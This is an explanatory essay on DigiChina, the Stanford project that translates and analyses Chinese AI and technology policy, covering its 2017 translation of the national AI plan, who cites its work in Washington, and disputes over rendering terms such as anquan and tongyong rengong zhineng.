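# DigiChina's influence on Western understanding of Chinese AI governance

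## What is DigiChina, and how does it turn a Chinese document into an English source?

DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy into English and explains it. A group of specialists started it in the summer of 2017, when China's government published a national plan for artificial intelligence with goals up to 2030. Its subjects include cybersecurity law, data governance, AI and China's push for technological independence, and its work is free to read. Researchers, journalists and officials who don't read Chinese need someone to select Chinese rules, translate them and explain them in context. DigiChina was one of the first groups to do this for AI policy.

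### The documents

China has no single AI law. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, published by the legal directory The Legal 500, describes a layered system of general legislation, narrower measures that each target one technology, and technical standards.

The broadest documents are plans from the State Council, the executive branch of the central government. In a plan, the State Council sets goals, sometimes more than a decade ahead, and tells ministries what to work on, including which rules to write later. Most of the binding rules on AI services then come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC usually publishes a draft for comment first, which it may change before the rule takes effect. For the recent rules on AI services that imitate human companions, regulators published the draft on 27 December 2025, adopted the rules on 10 April 2026 and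 brought them into force on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The wording can change considerably between the draft and the final rule. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) on a proposed AI law notes that regulators significantly revised the April 2023 draft of their generative AI rules before the rules took effect that August.

Standards are easy to overlook because they are formally voluntary, but regulators can give force to a standard by citing it in a regulation. *China's Ambitious Rules to Secure 'Critical Information Infrastructure'* (2017), one of DigiChina's first articles, explained this mechanism to English readers.

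In April 2025 the Politburo, the top leadership of the Communist Party, held a closed study session on AI. At these sessions, an expert lectures and Xi Jinping speaks on the subject. DigiChina notes that it was the second such session on AI, after one in 2018. The state news agency Xinhua usually publishes an official summary afterwards, called a readout, but outsiders get no transcript.

Chinese plans, rules and readouts were already on public websites in 2017, but few Western readers could use them. In a 2018 announcement that DigiChina keeps on its site, Anne-Marie Slaughter, who headed the Washington think tank New America, blamed the language barrier and the unusual workings of China's system. Tim Hwang, who ran an AI ethics fund at Harvard and MIT, wrote in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that international discussion of Chinese AI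 policy often took place "in a vacuum". Both were announcing a grant to fix the problem, so they had reason to exaggerate it. But Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, describes a similar problem in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. People in Washington often assured him that nobody could know what China was doing on technology policy because it was all secret. He answers that the system is often opaque, but that a person who reads Chinese can still learn a lot about what the government is planning.

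### From a blog to Stanford

The oldest part of DigiChina is a blog called China Copyright and Media. Rogier Creemers, who has a doctorate in law and teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, had for years used it to post his translations of Chinese rules on media, copyright, ideology and technology, which he did mostly by himself. More than 800 academic papers have cited the blog, according to DigiChina. That figure is for the older site and covers much that has nothing to do with AI, but it suggests that scholars wanted this kind of material before DigiChina existed.

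In July 2017 Creemers was working with Webster, who had been a journalist in Beijing and was then at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, and Paul Triolo of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. In *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations (Draft for Comment)*, Webster, Triolo and Creemers (2017) translated new draft rules on network security in sectors such as power, finance and health care. The translation appeared on Creemers's blog, and a DigiChina analysis followed on 14 July. Webster, who says he "was roped into" the project, recalls that the group worked informally before approaching New America, which agreed to host it.

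Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese technology and its military uses, joined the other three to translate the AI plan. Samm Sacks, a former analyst and Chinese linguist in the US intelligence community, is a senior editor of DigiChina. By 2019 she was leading its work on data governance at New America, according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019).

Webster hopes that researchers and policy thinkers of any ideology will use the translations to "engage with the real and messy evolution of Chinese tech policy". He considers phrases such as "AI arms race" and "decoupling" useful for framing debate but too quick to assume how things will turn out. The project has therefore always assumed that people who read the documents will find these slogans too simple, though readers may not reach that conclusion.

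DigiChina started its work before it received grants. When the Harvard-MIT initiative gave it $250,000 in 2018, it had already published 12 scholars from 10 organisations, and Hwang described its translators as volunteers. On 6 June 2019 New America (2019) announced that Stanford would become a partner. Ian Wallace, who directed the think tank's cybersecurity programme, said that the project needed a university to reach its potential. In July 2020 the Ford Foundation gave $350,000 over two years, which Webster said was enough to "keep the lights on". At about that time he counted more than 40 contributors and more than 80 translations and analyses.

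DigiChina's move to Stanford took until 2021. All new work has appeared there since March of that year, and the older work followed in October, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). DigiChina still names the Ford Foundation as its major funder. In November 2024 the foundation approved another $485,000 for the Stanford centre where Webster works, to support research on advanced technology in China. The grant description does not mention DigiChina, so it is unclear how much of the money, if any, goes to the project.

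### Twelve days in July

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) is the best example of how DigiChina works. The State Council released the plan in Chinese on 20 July 2017. For the next week and a half, English readers depended on summaries such as The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), which quoted a few phrases and described the rest. Anyone who doubted a summary had to check the Chinese text.

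On 1 August DigiChina published the whole text in English, which it described as the first complete translation. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) lists its four translators at the top, with employers for all but Kania. John Costello, a fellow at New America, read the text and sent comments that improved it. The translators took responsibility for any remaining errors and gave an e-mail address for corrections.

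The translators stayed close to the Chinese text. Official Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence. Where English needs one, they added it in square brackets, as in "[China] must", so readers can tell that the word isn't in the original. They kept slogans such as the "four comprehensives" without explaining them. This makes the translations hard to read, but a specialist can see roughly what the drafters wrote.

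The speed of the work also led to inconsistencies. In the opening sections, the translators use "swarm intelligence" for 群体智能, a Chinese term that means many agents solving a problem together. In the third section it becomes "mass intelligence", and at about the same point the spelling changes from "defense" to "defence". These changes seem to mark where one translator's share ended and another's began. They are harmless to someone reading from start to finish, but they can mislead someone who counts how often a term appears in the English text.

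The four published a commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), on the same day. It has three parts: Creemers on the plan's roots in central planning, Triolo and Webster on the officials and companies that stood to gain from it, and Kania on home-grown innovation and military use. Pairing the commentary with the translation was a deliberate part of the method, and it gives readers information that the translation alone can't. For instance, Creemers warned that the drafters had included some phrases to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy rather than to affect policy, and the English text doesn't mark which ones.

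The translation first appeared as a PDF under the title "Next Generation", which The Diplomat had also used. In October 2018, Webster added a note to the web version saying that he had changed "Next" to "New" to match DigiChina's other articles and had updated the e-mail address. The rest was unchanged from 2017, and the original PDF remained available. This title change explains why the same plan appears in English under two names.

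The invitation to report errors is harder to assess. At least one reader found a substantial problem within weeks. When fortyeridania (2017) posted *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* on the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter, Wei Dai, objected to the translation of the part on AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", and he pointed out that the translators had used "security" throughout that part without considering which meaning fit the context. He posted his own version, with "AI safety supervision and evaluation system" in the heading. It is unknown whether he also wrote to the translators. Webster's note of the following year rules out any change to the wording, so DigiChina's readers continued to see "security" in a passage that Wei Dai took to be largely about safety.

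### Fewer translations, more commentary

DigiChina has always published more than full translations. In October 2019 it published a report on AI policy with contributions from 14 specialists, and it began a second in February 2020. Its topic guides each gather everything DigiChina has published on one law. The same database also includes older texts from Creemers's blog, which are labeled with their origin. Some of these carry a warning that nobody has double-checked them or made them consistent with the rest.

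For a DigiChina Forum, the editors pick one document or event and ask several specialists to comment on it, each in a few paragraphs and under their own name. The specialists do not have to agree. Eight specialists commented in the Forum on the 2025 Politburo session. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan includes comments from a consultant on computing power and a scholar of climate politics, who calls the plan disappointing.

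Each Lexicon entry examines a single term and explains what its English equivalent leaves out. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) does this for "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Some Chinese writers use words built on *dàilǐ* (代理), a proxy who acts on someone's behalf. Others prefer *zhìnéngtǐ* (智能体), an "intelligent entity", which stresses the system's independence. A government think tank has used both, sometimes adding the English word "agent" for clarity. The entry's subtitle described specific regulation as nascent, but this was soon outdated. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies issued a policy framework for agents, the country's first according to the newsletter Geopolitechs (*China's first policy framework for AI agents*).

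The mix has shifted since 2023. These are the main AI items that DigiChina announced in its newsletter or put on its site:

| Date | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | CAC draft rules on generative AI | Translation |
| August 2023 | Scholars' proposal for an AI law | Forum |
| February 2025 | China's new AI safety institute | Article |
| May 2025 | Xi's Politburo session on AI | Forum |
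| October 2025 | Chinese terms for "agentic AI" | Lexicon entry |
| December 2025 | Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Report |
| March 2026 | Technology in the 15th Five-Year Plan | Forum |

One of them is a translation, and it is the oldest item. This is evidence of a change in emphasis, but it does not prove that DigiChina stopped translating, because the project may have added translations to its database without announcing them in the newsletter.

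Other groups were meanwhile translating the new texts, especially the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET translated the State Council's main AI policy of 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which calls for AI in almost every industry. Its other translations include *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a draft rule on ethics reviews, and *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a scholars' draft by Zhang and Yang. CSET works more like a publisher. A commercial translation company translated *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026), which covers the use of AI in government offices, and CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, edited the English. The first page links to an archived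 copy of the Chinese. The Chinese text dates from October 2025 and the translation from July 2026. DigiChina's volunteers had needed twelve days for the AIDP, but one document from each group is too little to compare their speed.

Newsletters can publish translations faster than think tanks. After China issued its final rule on AI ethics reviews in April 2026, the newsletter Geopolitechs published a full unofficial translation in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, while CSET was still promising one in the note to its translation of the draft. Other institutions also received funding for similar work. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $250,000 to another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, for a platform like DigiChina. With others doing this work, DigiChina had less reason to translate every new rule itself.

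The groups overlap more than they compete. Murphy wrote one of the comments in DigiChina's Forum on the Five-Year Plan. CSET's notes to a translation about AI in manufacturing link to a DigiChina lexicon entry on *wangluo qiangguo* (网络强国), a slogan that DigiChina's contributors translate as "cyber superpower".

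## Who cites its translations, and what do the citations show?

DigiChina's translations have reached congressional researchers, expert witnesses, the US Air Force and several universities. Some of these readers cite only the English text and probably depend on it. Others read Chinese and link to the translation for people who don't. They would probably have written much the same thing without DigiChina, so their citations are weaker evidence of influence.

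### Readers in Washington

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a November 2020 report for members of Congress, cites the AIDP translation on its first page to support the claim that China plans to take the lead in AI by 2030. The footnote gives no Chinese source, so the analysts seem to have relied on the English. They credit New America and never mention DigiChina. The same footnote cites a Wired article about a "new global arms race" in AI, one of the slogans that Webster hoped the translations would complicate.

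In the chapter on China, the analysts quote the plan more closely, including its description of AI as a "strategic technology" and its target of a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan (about $21.7 billion) by 2020. They sensibly warn that this is a hoped-for value for the whole industry, and that there are no credible public figures for China's spending on military AI. But they get the plan's best-known target wrong, even though they had the whole plan in English. They write that China aims to reach "world leading levels" of AI investment by 2030. According to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, the goal is for AI theory, technology and applications to reach that level, and investment is only a means to it.

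On Chinese military AI, the analysts relied much more on *Battlefield Singularity*, a study by Elsa Kania, one of the plan's four translators, than on the plan. Eight footnotes in the China chapter cite her study and two cite the plan. She may have shaped what Congress read about China more through her own analysis than through the translation.

Luong (2024), an analyst at CSET, cites the plan in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She uses it to show that Beijing wants companies and other non-state actors, as well as government bodies, to help it pursue global leadership in AI. Later she cites it for China's goal of becoming the global centre for AI by 2030 and for the instruction that Chinese firms should "go out" and invest abroad. Her first footnote gives the Chinese title, an archived copy of the original, and the location of the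 English translation. She cites Chinese sources throughout, so she probably added the translation for the commissioners. For several other documents, including the 14th Five-Year Plan, she refers them to CSET's translations.

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified in April 2026 before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. He cited two national programmes as evidence, linking to DigiChina for the AIDP and to CSET for the 2025 "AI Plus" policy.

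The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research centre on China, reposted the translation of the plan in its *In Their Own Words* series and thanked DigiChina for it. The page includes the translators' introduction, which calls the plan "aspirational", a useful caution for military readers. But it omits their sentence directing readers to the commentary that DigiChina had deliberately paired with the translation. Air Force readers who started from this page could easily have missed the commentary.

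On another page, the China Aerospace Studies Institute recommends DigiChina as "of great use to the China research community" and links to nine more translations. Two are about AI governance: a Chinese expert group's principles for "responsible AI" and a pledge drafted by an industry alliance. Most of the rest cover cybersecurity and data. The institute calls the AIDP "of particular interest" to its own community, so it seems to have chosen the plan with its readers in mind.

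All of these readers are American. Their citations don't show how much officials in London or Brussels use the translations.

### Researchers and journalists

CSET's translators are better placed than most people to judge DigiChina's work. They translated Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the readout of that year's session on AI. In a note on the 2018 session, they referred readers to DigiChina's translation of its readout. They could have translated it themselves, so the note suggests that they trusted DigiChina's. CSET's website also has an announcement of DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* (2019).

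A repository at the Australian National University holds a copy of DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The archivists took it from DigiChina's site on 17 May 2023, five weeks after the CAC published the draft and before regulators revised it. Historians comparing the draft with the final rules will be able to find the English text there even if DigiChina's site disappears. But the copy shows only that someone thought the text worth keeping, not that anyone has read it.

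*China AI Strategy*, from DataGovHub at George Washington University, uses the AIDP translation to answer a standard set of questions, such as whether the plan covers personal data and whether the government consulted the public. It credits the translation to New America. In its summary, China should be "the world's primary leader in AI" by 2030. The word "primary" comes from the translation by Creemers and colleagues, in which China is to become the world's primary centre for AI innovation. Describing China as a leader in AI as a whole, rather than a centre for innovation, makes the claim somewhat broader.

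Some of the most careful research doesn't use DigiChina. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents to find subjects the two countries could usefully discuss. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals. The team found the government documents through Digital Policy Alert and a report by Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety in China. The translations they credit are by CSET, the site China Law Translate and Jeffrey Ding, a co-author.

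A fairly innocent explanation for this is that the team mostly chose documents from 2023 or later, which rules out the AIDP, and that people who can read the original have little need of a translation. But CSET influenced the study in a way that a list of cited translations wouldn't show. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted AGORA, CSET's classification of AI risks and policies, and used it to sort every passage. AGORA therefore helped determine what they looked for in the documents, which is arguably a deeper influence than translating one of them.

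Saad Siddiqui certainly knew DigiChina's work. He is one of four compilers of *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025), a reading list for people who mostly can't read Chinese. Its section on broad approaches to AI policy lists DigiChina's Forum on the 2025 Politburo session second, after Concordia AI's reports. The AIDP translation is further down, among "older resources" that could still be good starting points. The list also includes DigiChina's Forum on the proposed AI law and its translation of the "responsible AI" principles. The compilers recommend DigiChina for both translations and specialists' opinions, but they send newcomers to the opinions first.

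Journalists' use of translations is harder to trace because newspapers seldom print footnotes. Newsletter writers tend to be more open about their sources. Zhang (2023) wrote *China's New AI Regulations* for the newsletter ChinaTalk three days after the CAC released its generative AI draft. She worked from China Law Translate's version and mentioned that DigiChina had also made one. English readers had waited twelve days for one full translation of the AIDP in 2017, but had two translations of the 2023 draft to choose from within three days.

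### The other translators

Wagner and colleagues list enough material from each group to show how the work divides up:

| Group | What it mainly offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | Early plans and draft rules, specialists' comments | The AIDP |
| CSET | Plans, standards and funding notices, studies based on data | A 2023 guide to funding for explainable AI |
| China Law Translate | Laws and regulations | The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms |
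| Concordia AI | Regular overviews of safety policy, research and diplomacy | *State of AI Safety in China* |
| ChinAI (Jeffrey Ding) | Articles and reports by Chinese experts and companies | Tencent's report on model safety |
| ChinaTalk | News analysis and explainers | How China's algorithm registry works |

The Center for Strategic and International Studies also has a translation project, Interpret: China, which covers speeches and essays by officials and scholars on many subjects besides AI.

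These groups often produce different kinds of work on the same rule. For the generative AI measures, a newcomer could read DigiChina's translation of the draft, the lawyer Jeremy Daum's comparison of the draft and final versions, and ChinaTalk's account of how regulators apply the rules. DigiChina would deserve only part of the credit for that reader's understanding of the measures.

DigiChina's share also seems smaller for recent documents. In August 2025 the State Council issued the "AI Plus" policy, its most important AI plan since the AIDP. Chan linked to CSET's translation. For *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan had Anthropic's model Claude translate the policy and set the English beside the Chinese. He wrote that he had not gone through it line by line, but that what he did check "looked good". ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* also used Claude to make side-by-side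 texts, and thanked Sheehan.

Machine translation mainly makes a difference to people who can check the result. In June 2025, Wagner and colleagues warned those who can't that a machine translation won't show why an official chose a particular word. Models have become much better since, but the warning also applies to human translations without notes. Now that anyone can get a rough English text in minutes, DigiChina's remaining contribution may be commentary like Creemers's on the AIDP.

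### From use to influence

Readers of the AIDP translation still disagree about what the plan means, even on the main points. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues almost the opposite of what Chan told Congress six months later. Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, thinks that China's leaders have worked towards AGI since 2017 and now treat it as an explicit goal. In his view, research on the most advanced models and the spread of AI through the economy are two halves of one strategy, so evidence that officials care about spreading AI doesn't show that they are indifferent to advanced research.

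Chan cites the AIDP as a programme for putting AI to work in industry and services, while Johnson quotes its line about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Johnson links to the Chinese original and Chan links to DigiChina, but the translation probably didn't cause the disagreement. The Chinese term in Johnson's quotation, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and knowing Chinese doesn't settle which one the drafters meant. Later in the article, Johnson writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet use the term by name, which contradicts the line he quoted.

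The plan is long and covers basic research, industry, defence and regulation, so people with very different views can all find support in it. DigiChina recalls that the plan's four translators also "split up to provide three different views of its significance". A translation is valuable because it lets a committee member who hears from both Chan and Johnson look up the passages and judge for herself, but that doesn't mean it persuades her.

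Chan would have lost very little without the translation. His case rests mainly on what Chinese companies do. Partly because they have less money and fewer advanced chips than American firms, they make models cheaper to run, release them for anyone to download and put AI into robots. He links to the plan once, in his opening paragraph. The Congressional Research Service would probably have lost more, since its analysts quote the English wording and cite no Chinese text, though they could still have found the 2030 goal in news reports.

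*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) shows that an account of the AIDP can draw heavily on evidence from outside the plan. It uses the AIDP for China's ambition to become "a global leader" by 2030, but focuses more on what happened next. Singer and Sheehan explain that the state already had a large system of venture capital funds, and that the plan's novelty was to direct that system towards AI. Their programme at the Carnegie Endowment works from Chinese sources, data and fieldwork. A reader who learned about the funds from them would have relied very little on a translation of the plan, even if both works appeared in the same footnote.

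The best sign of influence may be a translator's word choice appearing in someone else's work. The DataGovHub summary includes "AI security assessments" among the plan's goals for 2025. The AIDP translators favoured "security" for the Chinese word *anquan*, and a reader of the summary can't tell that "safety" was also possible. This is weak evidence, since other translators might have made the same choice, but it is more specific than a link because it shows the translation's wording reaching people who may never have opened it.

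Counting citations accurately would be hard. DigiChina's citation figure for Creemers's older blog doesn't cover the AIDP translation. That translation exists as a PDF and a web page and has appeared at two institutions' web addresses, and the Air Force has reposted it. The plan also has two English titles, and Singer and Sheehan shorten its name to NAIDP. A search for "DigiChina" would miss the congressional report, which credits New America and links to a PDF whose address doesn't include the project's name.

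To count citations reliably, a researcher would need to combine those to all these versions and record which claim each one supports. The researcher would also need to separate authors who quote the English from those who only link to it, note whether they also cite the Chinese, and compare these works with others that discuss the plan without using DigiChina's text. A hundred citations would be stronger evidence of influence if nearly everyone writing about the plan used the translation than if most authors used the original or a news report.

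Even then, the count would only measure use. To find out whether the translation changed anyone's mind, a researcher could compare what people wrote about the plan in the twelve days before the translation appeared with what the same people wrote afterwards. If those who couldn't read Chinese corrected their claims or made them more precise, and those who could read it did not, the translation would be a likely cause.

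## Which misreadings has it tried to correct, and did the corrections hold?

DigiChina's contributors sometimes named a reading they thought was wrong and explained why. If later writers dropped that reading, DigiChina may have contributed to the change, so these corrections test its influence more directly than citations do. Three disputes are documented well enough to check: what the AIDP was for, whether China has committed itself to AGI, and how to translate *anquan*.

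### A plan for world domination?

The common reading of the AIDP appeared two days after the State Council released the plan. Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017) presented it as a challenge to the United States at a time of tension over military AI. That reading is milder than "world domination", and it is fair but incomplete. The drafters did want a "first-mover advantage" and for China to "occupy the commanding heights" of the technology.

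In the brief that Creemers and colleagues published with their translation, Creemers accepted that the plan was ambitious but objected to seeing it merely as a "ploy for world domination". He explained that Chinese planners name the "dominant contradiction" of the period, meaning its most basic tension, and derive smaller problems from it layer by layer. In 2017 the leadership saw that tension as the gap between the nation's material needs and its low productivity. AI was a new tool for closing the gap, after years of putting government and the economy online. This explains why military modernisation was only one of the plan's many goals, alongside health care costs in an ageing country, city traffic and the conduct of civil servants.

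He therefore called the plan "not a moonshot". The Apollo programme had a single, clear objective, whereas he compared the AIDP to a list for Santa, with little on how to achieve its goals beyond spending money. He also warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing the plan as empty words, because leaders had put political capital behind it and he expected considerable resources to follow.

Triolo and Webster traced the plan to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and could regain some by linking AI to nearly every other science programme. They didn't expect the ministry's officials to lead AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers. They thought China would be among the leaders in several AI applications by 2030, but perhaps not because of a government plan.

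In the third part of the same brief, Kania came much closer to the reading that Creemers was trying to correct. She wrote that China might lead the AI revolution, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". She described how the drafters wanted civilian and military researchers to share advances, and how AI might support command decisions and change how the Chinese military fights. She also cautioned that China had produced few major original results, that its chips lagged, and that moving a technology from civilian to military use is not straightforward. But a reader who expected China to seek supremacy could find support in DigiChina's own analysis.

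The forecast about companies has held up better than the one about the science ministry. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) repeated that China's technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists five top Chinese labs, all of them companies, though one began at Tsinghua University and the state subsidises the industry. But DigiChina's *Translation* of a three-year action plan for 2018 to 2020 shows that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology soon joined the science ministry in carrying out the AIDP, with its own programme centred on manufacturing.

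It is less clear whether Creemers's correction changed how people wrote about the plan. Luong cites DigiChina's translation for a "broad set of objectives" and lists manufacturing, health care, transport and public administration before the military. Her list is close to Creemers's account, but she cites the plan, not the commentary, and could have made the list from the plan alone. Her paper also opens with a contest that will shape the global balance of power "for decades".

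Writers for a general audience seem to have changed even less. *China's AI Ambitions*, from the European Chamber, the European business association in China, describes the plan's target as becoming "the dominant global player" by 2030. Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026), about Xi's speech at an AI conference in Shanghai that July, refers to a vision "to challenge US dominance in the sector", almost the same words Reuters had used nine years earlier.

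### Has China committed itself to AGI?

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's priorities from 2026 to 2030, has half a sentence on the subject. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, the plan calls for exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (探索通用人工智能发展路径).

Some English readers took this as a declaration. One posted the line on LessWrong under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A commenter answered that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and linked to an article arguing for the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The reply was "Certainly changes things", but the correction held only in part. A later comment pointed out that a five-year plan usually affects the promotion of provincial leaders, so the same words commit more resources in such a plan than in the AIDP.

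In DigiChina's March 2026 Forum on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan also translated the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI". In her view, it describes the range of uses an AI tool has, while American definitions of AGI usually emphasise human-like intelligence. She noted that the term appears in the Five-Year Plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, and concluded that Beijing considers AGI worth exploring over several years but not urgent. In the same Forum, Triolo wrote that the plan's drafters "even" call for exploring "artificial general intelligence". Costigan and Webster, who edited the Forum, left both translations in place.

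Triolo and Costigan disagree less than their wording suggests, and neither describes a crash programme. Triolo mentions AGI at the end of a long list, and his main point is that AI has become the organising idea for upgrading all of Chinese industry.

Luong agrees with Costigan about the term "general AI". She defines it as China's name for broadly capable systems that serve goals such as factory productivity, and distinguishes it from AGI. This can't be credited to DigiChina, because her note 90 cites the Chinese text of the Five-Year Plan on Xinhua's website and she relies on a 2022 CSET report for the distinction. She still blurs the two ideas somewhat, since she quotes the plan's line just after discussing Chinese scientists who hope to reach AGI through robots, and writes that state policy mirrors their research.

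William Hannas, that CSET report's lead author, has since rejected the distinction. Kuo interviewed him and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang for *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*. They said that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the concept that Wang's colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising as "AGI". They also said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found writers using the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

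This is better evidence than Costigan's brief gloss, but it doesn't settle what officials mean. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide dates the term's first appearance in a Politburo readout to April 2023. A state newspaper then defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This describes more than a tool with many uses, but it includes no comparison with humans. *Tongyong* can also have a more modest meaning. In an industry ministry readout that Johnson quotes, "general" large models just means general-purpose models, as opposed to models built for one industry.

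Translators have not agreed on how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it in 2023, and CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* uses "General Purpose" in the title of those measures. CSET's translators made the same choice in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an article based on an interview with a scientist who wants to model human cognition, but "general purpose" understates what he is trying to build.

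| Writer | Document | English for 通用人工智能 |
|---|---|---|
| Costigan | 15th Five-Year Plan | General-purpose AI |
| Triolo | 15th Five-Year Plan | Artificial general intelligence |
| Luong | 15th Five-Year Plan | General artificial intelligence |
| CSET | Beijing's 2023 measures | General-purpose AI |
| Heide | Beijing's 2023 measures | General AI |
| Johnson | Beijing's 2023 measures | AGI |

According to Johnson, Beijing officials called in the city's measures for "exploring new paths" to *tongyong rengong zhineng* through robots and brain-inspired systems. The national Five-Year Plan contains an almost identical phrase, also after a reference to AI in robots. Its drafters therefore probably meant the research that Chinese scientists themselves call AGI, which counts against Costigan's translation.

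Her view of Beijing's priorities is easier to defend. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to DigiChina's Forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Costigan says the half sentence is as close as the plan comes to AGI. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* reports no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the State Council's main AI policy of 2025.

Johnson, writing before the Five-Year Plan, supported his case with the same 2025 policy, citing its passages on AI agents and on large models for science, which he called "AGI-adjacent". These passages support his conclusion only if the drafters saw the technologies as steps towards AGI, which is the point in dispute. His evidence from cities is stronger. Beijing's city government has backed an AGI institute since 2020, and Shanghai started an AGI programme with named subfields in April 2025.

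Spending doesn't settle whether China is racing to AGI either. Luong cites an estimate that China's main cloud companies would invest less than $40 billion in 2025, against at least $350 billion for four American firms. The gap could mean that China isn't racing, or that it would like to but can't buy enough advanced chips. Trivium China suggests a third possibility, that officials follow trends. When Mark Zuckerberg promoted the metaverse, Chinese agencies adopted the word within a year and used it for policies on industrial virtual reality.

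The plan's half sentence probably does refer to AGI research, but it doesn't show that Beijing has made AGI a national priority. DigiChina's correction is useful for making that second point, but its translation is doubtful, and even DigiChina's own contributors haven't adopted the wording.

### Safety or security?

One misreading is to treat an English translator's word choice as the Chinese drafter's. Chinese officials often write that AI should be 安全、可靠、可控, and the first word can mean either "safe" or "secure". In their 2017 brief, Triolo and Webster translated the AIDP's version as "safe, reliable, and controllable". DigiChina's 2018 translation of the Politburo readout used "secure". When two contributors to DigiChina's 2025 Forum used "safe" again, Webster wrote in an editor's note that either word was possible and that the right one "varies by context". Someone who compared only the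 2018 and 2025 English texts could have concluded that Beijing's concern had shifted from state security to dangerous AI, even though the Chinese phrase hadn't changed.

Webster doesn't choose between "safety" and "security" in his note, so later writers have no real choice of his to follow or reject. They can only be as open about the ambiguity as he is. CSET does this at least in its translation on AI in manufacturing, explaining in a note that translators render *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both at their discretion. Readers learn that the word is ambiguous, but not what the drafters meant in a given sentence.

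In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words tend to occur within 15 words of each other in official AI policy texts from China, the European Union and the United States, dated 2023 to 2025. On their scale, 0 means two words occur together no more often than chance and 1 means they always occur together. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* had more connections than any other term, and its strongest was with "stability" (0.242). "Safety" was most strongly connected to "health" in the European texts (0.517) and to "robustness" in the American ones (0.383). They concluded that in China *anquan* is "operationally synonymous" with keeping social order.

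The figures are too weak for that. "Evaluation" and "rights" score 0.226 and 0.225, almost the same as "stability". The sample also seems tiny. Each appearance of a word can fall into as many as 15 overlapping stretches of text, so the 135 stretches Guo and Zhang count for "stability" probably come from about nine appearances. The American result for "robustness" seems to come from only one. The comparison is also uneven, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", while the English searches started from "safety" alone. Guo and Zhang do show that *anquan* is central to Chinese AI policy and often appears near words for testing, grading and registration. But a regulator could use those procedures to catch either a malfunctioning model or a politically unwelcome one.

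In its 2023 measures, Beijing pursued two aims that no single English word would cover. Heide reports that the city wanted security assessments for models that could sway public opinion on a large scale. It also wanted research on "intent alignment", or how to make AI do what people intend, a central subject of Western AI safety research.

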